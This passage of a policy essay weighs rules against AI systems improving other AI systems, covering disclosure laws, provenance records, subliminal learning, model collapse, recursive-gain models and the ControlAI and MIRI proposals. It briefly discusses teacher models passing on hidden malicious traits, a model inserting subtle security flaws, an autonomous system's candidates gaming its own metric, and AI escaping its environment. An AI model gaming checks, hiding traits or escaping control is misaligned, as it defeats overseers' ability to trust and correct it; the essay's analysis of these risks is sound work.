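Some of this bias survives training. In *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive*, Sander, Fernandez and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned student models on instructions and answers written by a watermarked model. The students then became more likely to predict the tokens that the watermark favours. Even when only 5% of the fine-tuning text was watermarked, the researchers could detect the bias in the students with less than a 1 in 100,000 chance of a false alarm.

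Testing a model for traces of a watermark could reveal a teacher model that the developer left out of its record. The test works only if the teacher's owner watermarked the teacher's output and shares the key, and later training on other text may weaken the trace, so finding no trace proves very little. Finding one is good evidence that the teacher's output entered the training data, but it doesn't show that the developer meant to use it, since the text could have come from ordinary web pages.

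### What disclosure laws require

Two laws already require developers to publish some information about synthetic data, but neither is meant to address self-improvement. The European law is mainly meant to help copyright holders and others enforce their rights, and the Californian law is meant to tell the public what went into a system.

Under the EU's AI Act, providers of general-purpose models must publish a summary of their training content, using the form in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025). Section 2.5 of the form covers synthetic data created for training "directly on the outputs of another AI model". It gives distillation and reinforcement learning from AI feedback as examples, so it covers some of the judgement sense of closure as well as the data sense. Providers must name the generating models that are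 on the market and give information about any others, including their own unreleased ones.

The form leaves out most of the information needed to apply a share threshold. Providers choose one of three ranges for the total amount of text, the highest being "more than 10 trillion tokens", and don't have to reveal the mix of sources. Section 2.5 also excludes the use of AI to "clean or enrich" data. The examples of enrichment are minor, such as captions for images, but a provider might argue that rephrasing a web page enriches it too. Section 2.5 would then not cover the 3 trillion rephrased tokens in the invented corpus. It is also unclear whether the phrase "another AI model" covers case B, in which a model learns from its own attempts.

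Providers can complete the forms without saying which models generated their data. In its summary for Astra, OpenAI says that "specialized internal and third-party models" generated data for purposes such as reasoning, coding and safety, but it names none of them. It also lists ChatGPT and Codex conversations as user data, although these normally contain the models' replies as well as what people typed. Google says in its summary that it may have used fine-tuned internal models, but it doesn't name them either.

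Compliance has improved from a low base. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) reports an exhaustive search that found five summaries published by 12 January 2026. Enforcement began on 2 August, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency*, a website that grew out of the same project, now lists 80 summaries and 46 models that seem to need one but have none. It gives the summary for Astra a C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness. One summary from PleIAs received an A+ for both, so developers can be informative within the form.

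California requires less disclosure. *California AB 2013 (AI Training Data)*, archived in AGORA's collection of AI legislation, requires developers to post documentation on twelve topics. The last is whether the system "used or continuously uses synthetic data generation in its development". A yes or no is enough, and explaining the synthetic data's purpose is optional. A 2025 amendment, archived in AGORA as *California AB-1170, SEC. 35 (Generative AI Training Data Documentation 2025)*, kept this item.

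The law defines synthetic data generation as a process that uses seed data to create artificial data with some of the same statistical characteristics. This definition describes rephrasing fairly well, but it fits a reasoning trace or a teacher model's probabilities less well. The law's definition of training includes testing and validation, so in this respect it is broader than the EU form. The documentation could therefore cover the data behind model-written evaluations.

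OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* covers synthetic data in one sentence: "We also develop our systems using synthetic data." Inflection AI's *Training Data Transparency Statement* (2025) is a little more specific and mentions "synthetic distilled data". According to the law firm Davis+Gilbert, the California statute has no specific penalty or enforcement mechanism, and xAI has sued the state's attorney general over it.

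An honest developer in case A, B or C would answer yes to the synthetic data question in both places, while one in case D would answer no. The published disclosures therefore have the same errors as the simple flag. They also confirm that AI-written training data is ordinary at the largest companies, so they are better evidence for the objection than for any particular violation.

### What a fuller record could add

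Defenders of provenance records can reasonably reply that the record considered so far is needlessly sparse and that a regulator could require more detail. A fuller entry might record that model 3 wrote a batch of geometry problems on 4 March, that an agent requested them because model 4 was weak in geometry, that the answers were checked against the answer key from a named textbook, and that a named researcher approved the batch.

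Such entries would sort the four cases correctly. In A and B, people would appear as planners and approvers. In C, agents would have made the requests and a person would have approved only the final run. In D, human names would appear only in the credits of the training text.

They would also make flags much more reliable. Suppose that agents planned the data recipe in 90% of prohibited runs and 5% of ordinary ones. Out of the same 1,000 runs, inspectors would flag 45 prohibited runs and about 48 ordinary ones, so a flagged run would have a 49% chance of being prohibited, compared with 5.1% under the simple flag. The 90% and 5% are invented too, and the 5% would rise as agents took over more routine planning. But an inspector with time for 100 investigations would clearly prefer the fuller record.

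A provenance record that named the checker would show whether a developer had kept an external standard. Two developers might train models on the same kind of self-written solutions, but one might check them against an answer key while the other, like R-Zero, used a majority vote of the model's own answers. The record might also show that an AI had written the test suite that a developer described as a verifier.

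An inspector could check many of the entries. If the developer keeps the prompt, the settings and the random seed, the named model should reproduce its text almost exactly. If the text is very unlikely to have come from that model, the entry is probably false. Omitted teacher models are harder to find, but a company that sells access to its model could compare its sales records with a customer's declared sources, and a watermark could point to a teacher that the developer did not declare.

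A complete graph would also help after something went wrong. If researchers discovered that model 3 had learned to insert a subtle security flaw into the code it wrote, an inspector could follow the arrows to every model that had trained on that code, directly or through another model. Food regulators use batch numbers similarly. If there were no such record, each developer would have to test its models without knowing which were at risk.

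### When the teacher's name matters

Reading the training data doesn't always reveal such inherited traits. The strongest evidence comes from research on subliminal learning, in which a student model picks up a trait from a teacher model through data that seems unrelated to the trait. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) summarises the original experiments by Cloud and colleagues (2025).

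Cloud and colleagues instructed a teacher model to love a particular animal, such as the owl, and then had it continue sequences of numbers. They kept only outputs made up entirely of numbers in the right format. Then they fine-tuned a student, which started as the same model without the instruction, on 10,000 of these sequences. GPT-4.1 nano named the owl as its favourite animal in 12% of its answers before this training and in more than 60% afterwards.

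In other experiments, the teacher had become generally malicious after training on insecure code. The researchers also removed numbers with sinister associations, such as 666. The student still gave harmful or hostile answers to about 10% of open-ended questions, while the original model gave none.

The effect largely disappeared when the teacher and student came from different base models. Cloud and colleagues explain this with a mathematical result. If two models start from the same weights, a small training step on any of the teacher's outputs moves the student towards the teacher, even in ways unrelated to the text.

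In a token count, the owl data would look like a small amount of harmless AI text, and a human reviewer or a content filter would pass it. An inspector could see the risk only from an entry that named the teacher, its instructions and the base model it shared with the student. Developers commonly use one member of a model family to teach another, so teacher and student may well share a base model.

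It is unclear how far the result extends. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes the effect to low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a fine-tuning method that saves compute by training a small set of added weights and leaving the original ones fixed. Other researchers had reproduced the effect in a small Gemma model. The strongest original results came from OpenAI's fine-tuning service, and the company hasn't disclosed how that service trains models. If the effect depends on LoRA, a full training run may be much less susceptible to it.

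Teachers can also pass on flaws without subliminal learning, and a reader may miss those too in a corpus of a trillion tokens, so recording the teacher's identity would be worthwhile either way. The record would also help in applying rules that count the computing power behind a teacher as well as its student. It wouldn't show whether people or agents were in charge, since a human team could run the owl experiment from start to finish, as Cloud and colleagues did.

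### Evidence and proof

Only the entries about who planned and approved the work distinguish cases A to D, so the record would distinguish them just as well without any information about the data. The reply therefore succeeds by making the provenance record more like a log of research decisions, which raises the question of how to measure the autonomy of research.

Developers write this log themselves, so it is better evidence that an AI contributed than that none did. A company could leave out a teacher model, or publish synthetic text on a website and later collect it as ordinary web data. A quarter of web pages already contain AI text, so the extra pages would be hard to notice.

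Even an accurate log can fail to show how carefully a person reviewed the data. Suppose that in each of two laboratories, agents propose 40 training batches a day and a researcher approves them all. One researcher spends the day reading samples, rerunning tests and sending earlier versions back. The other approves the whole list in the last five minutes before going home. If the logs contain only names and final decisions, a test that relies on them alone can't distinguish the two laboratories. Time stamps would reveal that the second researcher spent about seven seconds on each batch, but she could avoid this by spreading her approvals over the afternoon.

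An inconclusive log is still enough for an inspector if it shows which laboratory to visit, which batches to examine and whom to interview. A researcher who has really reviewed the batches can usually explain why she sent some of them back.

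## Whether routine loops compound from one model to the next

An inspector who visits the two laboratories can find out how carefully each researcher reviews the agents' work, but not whether that work is speeding up AI progress, and this speedup is a large part of the worry behind loop-closure rules. Supporters of such a rule can answer the objection by limiting the rule to feedback that compounds, in which a better model builds a better successor, which then improves its own successor by even more. On this view, distillation and training on checked attempts are harmless because a fixed standard limits their gains.

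Most published loops seem bounded. But a developer can run one bounded loop after another, and the series may compound even if no single loop does.

### How much published work is bounded

The broadest evidence is a survey of 1,250 papers by Chen and colleagues, who found that nearly all the work is bounded and audited by people. Of those papers, 393 concern systems that improve while in use, 340 training on a model's own data or rewards, 318 better evaluators, and 139 automated research. The other 60 cover theory, limits and safety.

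A model that trains against an answer key can at best get every answer right. The Red Queen Gödel Machine, one of the few open-ended systems, changes its evaluators along with the agents they score, so it has no fixed maximum.

The counts partly reflect how Chen and colleagues searched. They collected 871 papers with general queries and added 379 from searches aimed at evaluators, self-play and training during use. About 54 of the added papers were off topic. Three-quarters of the whole collection appeared in 2026, too recently to know which results will last. A laboratory might also keep a successful open-ended loop secret, in which case the survey would not include it.

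The published system closest to a closed loop is A-Evolve-Training. Over several weeks and four rounds, it ran the entire post-training of a 30-billion-parameter model without human involvement. It proposed changes to the data and the training recipe, launched the runs, read the evaluations and decided what to keep. The resulting model placed eighth out of roughly 4,000 on a public leaderboard, with a score of 0.86 compared with 0.87 for the best human entry. Partway through, new candidates set records on the system's own development metric without improving on the external target. The system detected this and began to count high scores on that metric against a candidate.

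A-Evolve-Training needed less supervision than case C allows, but its improvement was still bounded because people had set the objective and the range of possible changes. People can also stay in charge of a series of loops that has no obvious limit. For example, a team could train a model on a set of programming tasks until it solves nearly all of them, use that model to write a harder set, train the next model on the new set, and repeat. Each loop has a fixed standard, but the series can continue for as long as the team finds harder tasks.

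Chen and colleagues accept this point. None of the theoretical limits they review applies to bounded loops that people keep redirecting, and they think leading laboratories are arguably running just such loops now. Their clearest example of AI output feeding back into AI development is AlphaEvolve, Google's system for discovering algorithms. An automatic evaluator scores every program it proposes, so the search is bounded. But its discoveries include faster matrix-multiplication code, better data-centre scheduling and simpler circuits for AI chips, all of which can help Google build later models. A provenance record would not show these discoveries, or other AI-written code and chip designs.

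### How reliable the standard is

How far a bounded loop can go depends on the signal used to judge improvement. Chen and colleagues rank four kinds of signal from most to least reliable.

| Signal | Examples | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Formal verification | Proof checkers, type systems | Few tasks allow it |
| Execution feedback | Test suites, compilers, benchmarks | A wrong program can pass |
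| Learned judgement | Reward models, AI judges | The judge's own ability sets the limit, and training can exploit its errors |
| The model's own signals | Confidence, agreement among its answers | The easiest to game |

In the papers they surveyed, systems with signals nearer the top showed stronger self-improvement. They call this a qualitative pattern, not a measured law. A reliable signal isn't always enough. Lin's programming model, for example, collapsed even though its reward depended only on whether each program was correct.

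The Mirror Loop experiment tested the bottom of the ranking. Models from three providers criticised and revised their own answers for ten rounds without any external check. New information in each revision fell by 55%, and the models mostly reworded what they had already written. A single verification step in the third round restored progress.

A loop that covered all of AI research would also need a way to judge which ideas deserve an experiment, and no proof checker can do that. SoundnessBench tests a small part of this skill. Its developers reconstructed 1,099 research proposals from submissions to ICLR, a machine-learning conference, and compared models' assessments with the reviewers' scores for soundness. All twelve frontier models tended to be too optimistic. The ability to choose research questions is even harder to test, and Chen and colleagues found no benchmark that tests whether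 a model notices when a question is no longer worth answering.

### Model collapse

Training on a model's output without a good check can make its successors worse. Shumailov and colleagues made this problem famous in a 2024 *Nature* paper on training each generation of models on the output of the last. According to the summary in *On the Limits of Self-Improving in Large Language Models* (Zenil, 2026), the models rapidly lost diversity, and the rarest parts of the original data disappeared first. The effect appeared in simple statistical models, language models and image generators.

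Rare material can disappear by chance. Suppose one document in 1,000 mentions some obscure fact, and each generation trains on 1,000 documents sampled from the previous generation's output. The probability that a sample contains no mention of the fact is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. If the fact drops out of one generation, later generations can't recover it from each other's output.

How routine loops compound depends largely on whether generated data replaces the original data or is added to it. Suppose each model learns only one number, the average of some quantity, from batches of equal size. Sampling adds an independent error with variance s² to each batch's average. The first model trains on a real batch, and each model then generates a new batch.

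If each model trains only on the newest batch, the errors add up, and the hundredth model's estimate has a variance of

s² + s² + s² + … = 100s²

If developers keep every batch and train each model on the whole pool, the second batch is only half of the pool, the third is only a third, and so on. The variance is then

s² · (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/10,000) ≈ 1.63s²

It never exceeds π²/6 (about 1.64) times s², however many generations follow. Zenil cites experiments that show a similar contrast in real generative models, which degraded when synthetic data took over and remained stable when enough real data kept accumulating.

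Zenil turns the first case into a general argument about self-improvement. Let α be the share of the training signal that comes from outside the model. The average that the model learns then changes from one generation to the next according to

new average = (1 − α) · old average + α · true average + random error

If α is 0.1, each generation closes a tenth of the gap to the true average, and the variance settles at about 5.3 times the error variance that a single generation adds. If α is zero, nothing pulls the model back toward that average, so the variance keeps growing. A separate proof shows that the model's output also becomes less diverse when α is zero. Zenil concludes that a system can't improve indefinitely if it relies more and more on its own output and the outside signal fades to nothing.

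The argument assumes that each model imitates all of its training data, good and bad, and that each generation adds random error of the same size. Ordinary development often meets neither condition. In the example where developers kept every batch, real data made up only 1% of the pool by the hundredth model, and its share would keep falling toward zero. The error still stayed small because each new batch had less influence than the one before. A shrinking share of human data is therefore not enough to cause collapse.

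Checked data avoids degeneration for another reason, which is that the checking brings in outside signal. Zenil counts as outside signal anything whose correctness doesn't depend on the model, including simulator results and outputs that an external verifier has validated. A million proofs that a model wrote and a proof checker passed would therefore bring in outside signal, even though a provenance record would list them all as AI output. An AI judge offers less protection because, Zenil argues, a learned judge can degenerate too. Zenil also argues that a model will exploit a crude fixed check.

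However, this broad definition of outside signal weakens Zenil's larger conclusion, which assumes that a system receives less outside signal as it needs less human input. When AI agents train a model and measure how well it predicts human text, the result comes from outside the agents even if no person is watching. The proof may therefore not apply to case D, in which agents run everything but use only human text, just as it doesn't apply to case B. Model collapse is a reason to doubt systems that learn only from themselves, but not necessarily systems that work without people.

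Chen and colleagues say that nobody has established the minimum outside signal a loop needs. *Beyond the Black Box* (Gan, Ren and colleagues, 2026), a survey of language-model theory, lists the limits of self-improvement through synthetic data among the field's open challenges. A loop can also avoid collapse without compounding. In the example with the growing pool, the hundredth model was nearly as accurate as the first.

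### How much of an improvement comes back

Recursive gain, r, is how much of one improvement in AI capability returns as further improvement in the next development cycle. Suppose that a new training method makes a model one point better on some scale, and that this better model helps researchers make its successor a further r points better. Those r points lead to r² points in the following cycle, and so on. If r is below 1, the total is

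1 + r + r² + r³ + … = 1/(1 − r)

| Recursive gain r | Total after 3 further cycles | After 10 further cycles | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.25 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 0.5 | 1.88 | 2.00 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 3.44 | 6.86 | 10 |
| 1.0 | 4.00 | 11.00 | No limit |
| 1.1 | 4.64 | 18.53 | No limit |

A rule against compounding would most naturally set its threshold at 1, where the total no longer has a limit. But after three cycles the total at 1.1 is only about a third higher than at 0.9, which would be hard to detect with noisy benchmarks. By the time the difference became obvious, the developer would have trained several more models. The rule would also permit a loop at 0.9, which eventually makes every improvement ten times as large.

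In *From AGI to ASI* (2026), Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, write that AI systems could have recursive effects by curating or creating better training data for their successors, and that this is "plausibly already happening". They may well be right, but such a loop can exist and still have a small effect. With a recursive gain (r) of 0.2, it adds only a quarter to each improvement. Closure in the data sense means that r could be above zero, while the worry about runaway progress concerns values near or above 1.

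How much these loops compound probably varies a good deal between practices, because it depends on whether a better model makes better training material. Rephrasing is likely to compound little. If returns diminish once the rewriting model has more than about 3 billion parameters, as PleIAs reports, a much more capable rewriter produces only slightly more useful text. Training on checked attempts should compound more, because a stronger model solves some problems that its predecessor never solved and can then learn from those solutions. This continues only while developers can supply suitably difficult problems and a reliable way to check the solutions.

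The self-rewarding experiment by Yuan and colleagues gives some idea of how much better judging helps. The model's win rate rose by 5.44 percentage points in the first round and 5.06 in the second, so the second gain was 93% of the first. Its agreement with human rankings rose by 1.7 points and then 1.3, so the second gain was 76% of the first. Neither ratio is a clean estimate of r, because the second round also brought more examples and more training, which might have helped even if the judge had not improved, and because longer answers inflated the win rate.

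### The criticality model

A constant r is a simplification, since research tends to get harder once people have found the easy improvements. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) models the feedback with four quantities that can change over time.

- Gain (a) is how much a small improvement in AI's research ability would raise the productivity of AI research if nothing in the development process got in the way.
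- Closure (χ) is the share of that gain, from 0 to 1, that survives evaluation, integration, training and deployment.
- Hardness (σ) is how quickly further progress becomes more difficult as capability rises.
- Delay (τ) is how long an improvement takes to return as greater research productivity.

The first three determine the reproduction number:

R = χa/σ

The effect of a small improvement grows from cycle to cycle if R is above 1 and fades if R is below 1. With a gain of 3 and a hardness of 2, for example, R is 0.75 at a closure of 0.5 and 1.2 at a closure of 0.8. R plays much the same role as r. When R is constant and below 1, Burtsev's equation implies that the total effect of a small improvement over time is 1/(1 − R) times what it would be without feedback.

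Burtsev points out that closure in this model can be high even when people participate substantially, as long as they evaluate and integrate the AI's contributions efficiently. A highly autonomous process can have low closure if its outputs fail their tests or never reach the next model. A rule that counts human approvals could therefore permit a process that compounds strongly while forbidding one that achieves nothing.

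Autonomous work can also add little to the next model because its output isn't useful enough. Chen and colleagues cite SkillsBench, a test of written instructions that agents load while they work. Instructions written by people raised success rates by 16.2 percentage points, while those written by language models made no measurable difference. An agent that wrote such instructions all day without supervision would close a loop in one sense, but would contribute almost nothing to its successor.

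The model also shows which kinds of human oversight could stop compounding. Suppose that closure is 0.8 and R is 1.2. A researcher who approves every proposal changes neither number. If she rejects half of the proposals, and the rejected ones were as useful as the rest, closure falls to 0.4 and R to 0.6. A compulsory waiting period before each new model would only lengthen the delay, so improvements would still grow, but more slowly.

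However much a company spends, the delay τ prevents the effect of a small improvement from growing faster than ln(R)/τ per year. At an R of 1.2, the effect takes at least 1.9 years to double if the delay is half a year, and at least 3.8 years if the delay is one year. Longer delays would therefore give regulators more time to respond, though they wouldn't remove the feedback.

Burtsev simulates several levels of gain, assuming a delay of half a year and placing AGI (artificial general intelligence, or broad competence across many tasks) and superintelligence at chosen points on a capability scale. Without feedback, AGI arrives after 24 years in the simulations, which roughly matches expert surveys. The third column below follows from the paper's formulas.

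| Scenario | Gain (a) | Highest R | Years to AGI | Years from AGI to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 0 | 0 | 24.0 | 72.0 |
| Smooth scaling | 0.5 | 0.2 | 21.4 | 52.8 |
| Weak amplification | 3 | 1.1 | 12.9 | 11.8 |
| Temporary takeoff | 6 | 2.1 | 8.4 | 2.7 |
| Rapid transition | 15 | 5.3 | 4.5 | 0.5 |

These dates are illustrative, since Burtsev chose the gains to show different patterns and no direct measurements yet constrain them. The table is more useful as a warning against treating R = 1 as the point where feedback starts to matter. In the smooth scaling scenario, R stays far below 1, yet superintelligence arrives about 22 years earlier than without feedback. In the weak scenario, R rises only slightly above 1 and falls back well before AGI, but AGI still arrives in little more than half the time it takes without feedback.

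R eventually falls below 1 in the other scenarios too, because research becomes harder as capability approaches an assumed ceiling. A major scientific advance could raise that ceiling and start another period of amplification.

Compounding can also happen across companies. Suppose that an improvement at either of two companies leads to a further improvement 0.7 times as large at the same company and 0.4 times as large at the other. Each company's own loop has a reproduction number of 0.7, but the two together have a reproduction number of 1.1. Improvements can pass between companies through published methods, shared software, movement of staff and synthetic data. NVIDIA, for example, has used text from Alibaba, DeepSeek and OpenAI models. Under a rule that tested each company separately, both could pass because the tests would leave out the feedback between them.

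### What existing measurements cover

The available measurements cover overall progress, research productivity, or the effect of synthetic data on a single model. Burtsev finds that existing evidence doesn't separately identify gain, closure and hardness.

Overall progress has been fast, but much of it comes from spending. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute, which combines the amount of hardware with the efficiency of the algorithms, grows about tenfold a year. They attribute a factor of 1.5 to better hardware, 2.5 to greater investment and 3 to better algorithms. Hardware and investment alone would give growth of 3.75 times a year. AI systems that do research can most directly affect the algorithms, but the trend covers a decade in which people did most of that work. Fast progress is therefore weak evidence of compounding. In Burtsev's basic model, more spending speeds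 up research without changing R.

Economists have tried to measure the feedback more directly. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (July 2026), Cunningham and colleagues study self-sustaining acceleration, in which AI speeds up its own progress without growth in human labour, computing power or other outside inputs. Chan, Winter and colleagues rely on this work in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) to argue that productivity gains from automation have not yet reached the threshold for an intelligence explosion. They add that newer systems are probably approaching it.

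Chan and colleagues also ask what would happen once AI systems did all the research. The answer depends on the returns to research effort, which compare the speed-up from extra research labour with how quickly new ideas become harder to find. If the returns are above 1, progress accelerates. Ho and Whitfill's central estimates for three areas of AI research are between 1.2 and 1.9.

Averaged across the three areas, these estimates imply that every doubling of software quality makes progress about 31% faster, so each doubling takes 76% as long as the one before. If the first takes 4.5 months, the first nine take

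4.5 × (1 − 0.76⁹) / (1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months

By then progress would be more than ten times as fast as at the start. If the formula held forever, infinitely many doublings would fit into about 19 months, which is impossible. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that the formula must break down at some point, but nobody knows how much progress would happen before then.

The estimates are also very uncertain. In two of the three areas, the 90% intervals include values below 1, and the widest runs from 0.38 to 2.71. The historical data come from a period when computing power was growing quickly, so some gains credited to researchers may have come from more chips. But most estimates leave out post-training improvements, which could make the estimates too low.

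Computing power could also limit the feedback. Chen and colleagues describe Whitfill and Wu's study of four leading laboratories from 2014 to 2024. In its baseline version, research labour could substitute for computing power, so AI researchers could keep accelerating progress on a fixed supply of chips. In a second version, which accounted for the size of frontier experiments, the two were complements, so a shortage of chips would hold the researchers back. The same data can support either conclusion, depending on how much computing power useful experiments need.

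None of these figures isolates synthetic data. Chan and colleagues count it among software advances, together with better algorithms and research management, so their total doesn't show how much it contributed. Company figures such as the share of code that AI writes don't measure how much faster the work gets done.

Synthetic data might matter a great deal even if its gains don't compound from one model to the next. According to Chan and colleagues, the supply of internet text will probably grow too slowly after 2028 to support even the current rate of progress. Model-written text and model attempts that have been checked could remove that limit. This would sustain progress without making each successor's improvement larger than the last, so a rule that forbade synthetic data could slow development sharply even if there were no compounding.

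Experiments on individual models isolate the effect of synthetic data, but they rarely test whether a better model would have produced better data. NVIDIA's experiment with legal text, for example, compared training with and without the synthetic text, but didn't compare text from a weaker model with text from a stronger one.

A developer could test this directly by training the same successor twice. Suppose that model 1 scores 50 on some test and model 2 scores 60. The developer trains one copy of model 3 on data that model 1 wrote and another on data that model 2 wrote, keeping the amount of data, the topics and the checks the same. If the first copy scores 64 and the second 68, then the ten-point improvement from model 1 to model 2 has added four points to model 3's score through the data, a recursive gain of 0.4. A real test would need several benchmarks and repeated runs. It would be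 very expensive at frontier scale, but a developer could start with smaller models and check whether the gain changes with size.

Chen and colleagues found essentially no technical literature on how a developer could prove to an outsider that a training loop stays below a threshold. Even the paired experiment would cover only improvements made through training data. The faster code and chip designs from a system like AlphaEvolve would need a separate test.

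## Exemptions, approved methods and compute counts

Nobody can yet measure recursive gain at frontier scale, so people who want to prevent runaway self-improvement have proposed rules based on things that are easier to observe. ControlAI, a campaign organisation, would ban AI systems from improving other AI systems, with an exemption for minor help. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) would limit the computing power used in each training run and allow only approved methods in the larger runs. A third proposal would count and cap computing power, which raises the question of whether a model's total should include its teacher's.

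### A Narrow Path and the "major role" test

ControlAI published *A Narrow Path* in October 2024 as a plan to prevent anyone from building superintelligence for 20 years. Its first phase has four safety conditions: no AIs that improve AIs, no AIs that can break out of their environment, no AIs whose behaviour people can't bound in advance, and a limit on general intelligence to keep AI below superhuman level. The first condition, a loop-closure rule, is meant to keep feedback between AI systems slow enough for people to supervise and to stop anyone from using AI to get around the other three.

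The rule covers AI systems that have "a major role in the research or development of improving AIs". The plan would still let an AI write trivial functions, or let GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, correct typos, but it would not let a language model train itself by optimising its own parameters. Nearly every ordinary development practice falls between these examples.

In an online discussion when the plan came out, a critic argued that this line would probably be either far too strict to implement or far too weak to be useful. One of the critic's examples was a function that searches for good hyperparameters, the settings a developer chooses before training, such as how much each update changes the weights. The critic would call such a function trivial, yet its whole purpose is to make a model train better. Many programmers also let an assistant draft a function they could have written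 more slowly themselves, and then edit it. The critic saw no clear point at which the time saved would make the assistant's role major. The critic also expected laboratories to fight the rule hard because it interferes with their basic work.

The plan's authors asked whether the critic still found the rule too onerous after reading the detailed policy. They said it leaves most harmless software untouched because it applies only to "found systems", meaning AI produced by mathematical optimisation instead of written by people as code. The critic asked whether this definition didn't still cover nearly all useful AI, including ChatGPT, since gradient descent finds the weights of all these systems. If so, the rule would still be fairly onerous.

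The critic has the stronger argument, because the definition determines which systems the rule covers, but the original complaint was about how much help those systems may give.

Still, the definition usefully distinguishes found systems from programs that people write by hand, such as compilers, proof checkers and Python interpreters. A developer could use these handwritten programs freely to check a model's work. The reward model in RLHF, the judge in RLAIF and the small classifier that Hugging Face used to filter web pages are all found systems. The rule would therefore cover some AI influence that a provenance record leaves out, such as a model's selection of human-written text.

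Distillation probably falls under the prohibition. The teacher is a found system, and its role is hard to call minor because it sets the target for every token the student learns. If a developer could claim an exemption because a human-written algorithm does the optimising and the teacher only supplies data, much of what ControlAI wants to stop would also be exempt, since a human-written algorithm also updates the weights when a language model trains on its own output.

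RLAIF is no easier to exempt. In Constitutional AI, a feedback model made all the harmlessness comparisons, so its role was not minor. Rephrasing is closer to a borderline case. A small model that rewrites web pages adds no facts, but its rewrites can help the successor a lot. Its role is minor if judged by who supplied the content, but arguably major if judged by how much the successor gained.

### The case for the strict reading

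On a strict reading, the rule forbids cases A and B (ordinary distillation and training on checked attempts) as well as cases C and D, in which AI agents direct the work. A supporter can accept this result, which critics present as a fatal problem, because someone who thinks current development is heading towards disaster will not object to interrupting it. Governments have banned products in ordinary use before, including leaded petrol.

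Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, an essay against building smarter-than-human AI, shows why a supporter might want a strict rule. He writes that AI is contributing more and more to its own improvement, and that a runaway in capability is likely once AI systems are as good at AI research as people are, and has arguably already begun. If he is right, developers' routine use of AI to improve AI is a reason to act sooner.

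However, the strict reading would forbid RLHF as well as RLAIF, since both rely on a reward model. OpenAI used RLHF to make the first version of ChatGPT in 2022, so developers would have to give up a method that is older than most of the practices in dispute. They would also lose classifiers that remove harmful material from training data, and the AI feedback that made Anthropic's assistant less harmful.

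Drafters could exempt safety training, but the boundary would be hard to enforce. Anthropic trained one assistant on both its harmlessness comparisons and human comparisons for helpfulness. An exemption for the whole run would also cover the training that made the assistant more useful.

Even supporters who accept all these losses need a clear boundary, because ControlAI's plan would let regulators shut down training runs, revoke licences and prosecute individuals. An engineer who asks an AI assistant to write a data-cleaning script should be able to tell beforehand whether that is an offence. A ban on every use of found systems in AI development would be clear, but it would also forbid the typo corrections that the plan allows.

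### How the MIRI draft avoids the question

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft from MIRI, would limit the size of training runs and, within a middle range of sizes, the methods that developers may use. A coalition led by the United States and China would enforce these limits, which don't depend on whether an AI's help was major. Size is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual steps of arithmetic that chips perform during training.

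| Size of the run | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No report and no approval |
| Above 10²² FLOP | Advance report, inspectors' approval, approved techniques only |
| Above 10²³ FLOP, for post-training | Prohibited |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP, for any run | Prohibited |

Sixteen NVIDIA H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would perform 10²² FLOP in roughly a week and 10²⁴, the draft's upper limit, in two years. DeepSeek used about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train its V3 model, and by mid-2025 between 50 and 100 models had used more than 10²⁴ FLOP in training. The draft would therefore stop new frontier models even if people had written all the training data.

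In the middle range, the developer must report the run before it starts and hand over all the training code and data, along with an estimate of the compute. On-site inspectors from both the United States and China must approve the run in writing. They check that the code uses only techniques on an official list. The coalition's technical body can also ask for copies of the model during training and order a pause if the model's abilities or behaviour look worrying.

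Two of the draft's definitions cover AI-generated data. Its definition of a training run includes fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and "iterative self-play", so a developer can't escape the limits by arguing that a model is teaching itself. Its definition of frontier methods includes "data generation", alongside architectures and training algorithms. A developer could use a technique such as distillation or RLAIF in a run above 10²² FLOP only if the technique were on the list.

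The draft leaves the contents of the list to the technical body, which still has to decide which of these practices to allow. But that decision is easier than judging whether a laboratory's human input was sufficient. The body can make it once for each technique, before anyone starts a run, and an inspector can apply it by reading the code. If the code calls an AI judge and the list has no entry for AI judges, the run doesn't go ahead. A new method is also forbidden until the body approves it, whereas under a loop-closure rule a regulator has to notice the method and show that it closes a loop.

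The list of approved methods applies in the same way whether a person or an AI agent chose the method. Suppose agents plan a run of 5 × 10²² FLOP, as in case C, and use only rephrased text and reinforcement learning with a verifier. If both techniques are on the list, the inspectors could approve the run as they would for a human team.

A separate article on research might cover the agents' earlier work. It restricts improvements in training methods that would significantly raise capability towards superintelligence or dramatically reduce the compute superintelligence requires. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a sister version on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, goes further by restricting any improvement in frontier methods that would make models more capable or AI development more efficient. Its definition of frontier methods also includes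 data generation, so a better recipe for rewriting web pages could count as restricted research. Its article on training has no list of approved techniques, so the research rules matter more in deciding which techniques are allowed.

Scher and colleagues restrict research because a fixed compute limit weakens over time. They cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that needs 10²⁴ FLOP today would need only 10²² in a little over four years, and a developer could then train it without telling anyone. Better algorithms and better training data both contribute to this trend, so progress in synthetic data would help weaken the limit.

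Scher and colleagues would rather base the limits on a model's capabilities, but nobody can confidently predict these before training. They also want to stop progress before anyone builds AI systems that could automate AI research. The draft doesn't need to define a closed loop because it is meant to prevent the systems that could close one.

### Compute spent on writing the data

The draft counts the compute used in training runs, which are processes that optimise a model's parameters. A model that writes a million practice problems doesn't change any parameters while it writes them. Neither the definitions nor the article on training adds the compute used to write those problems to the successor's total.

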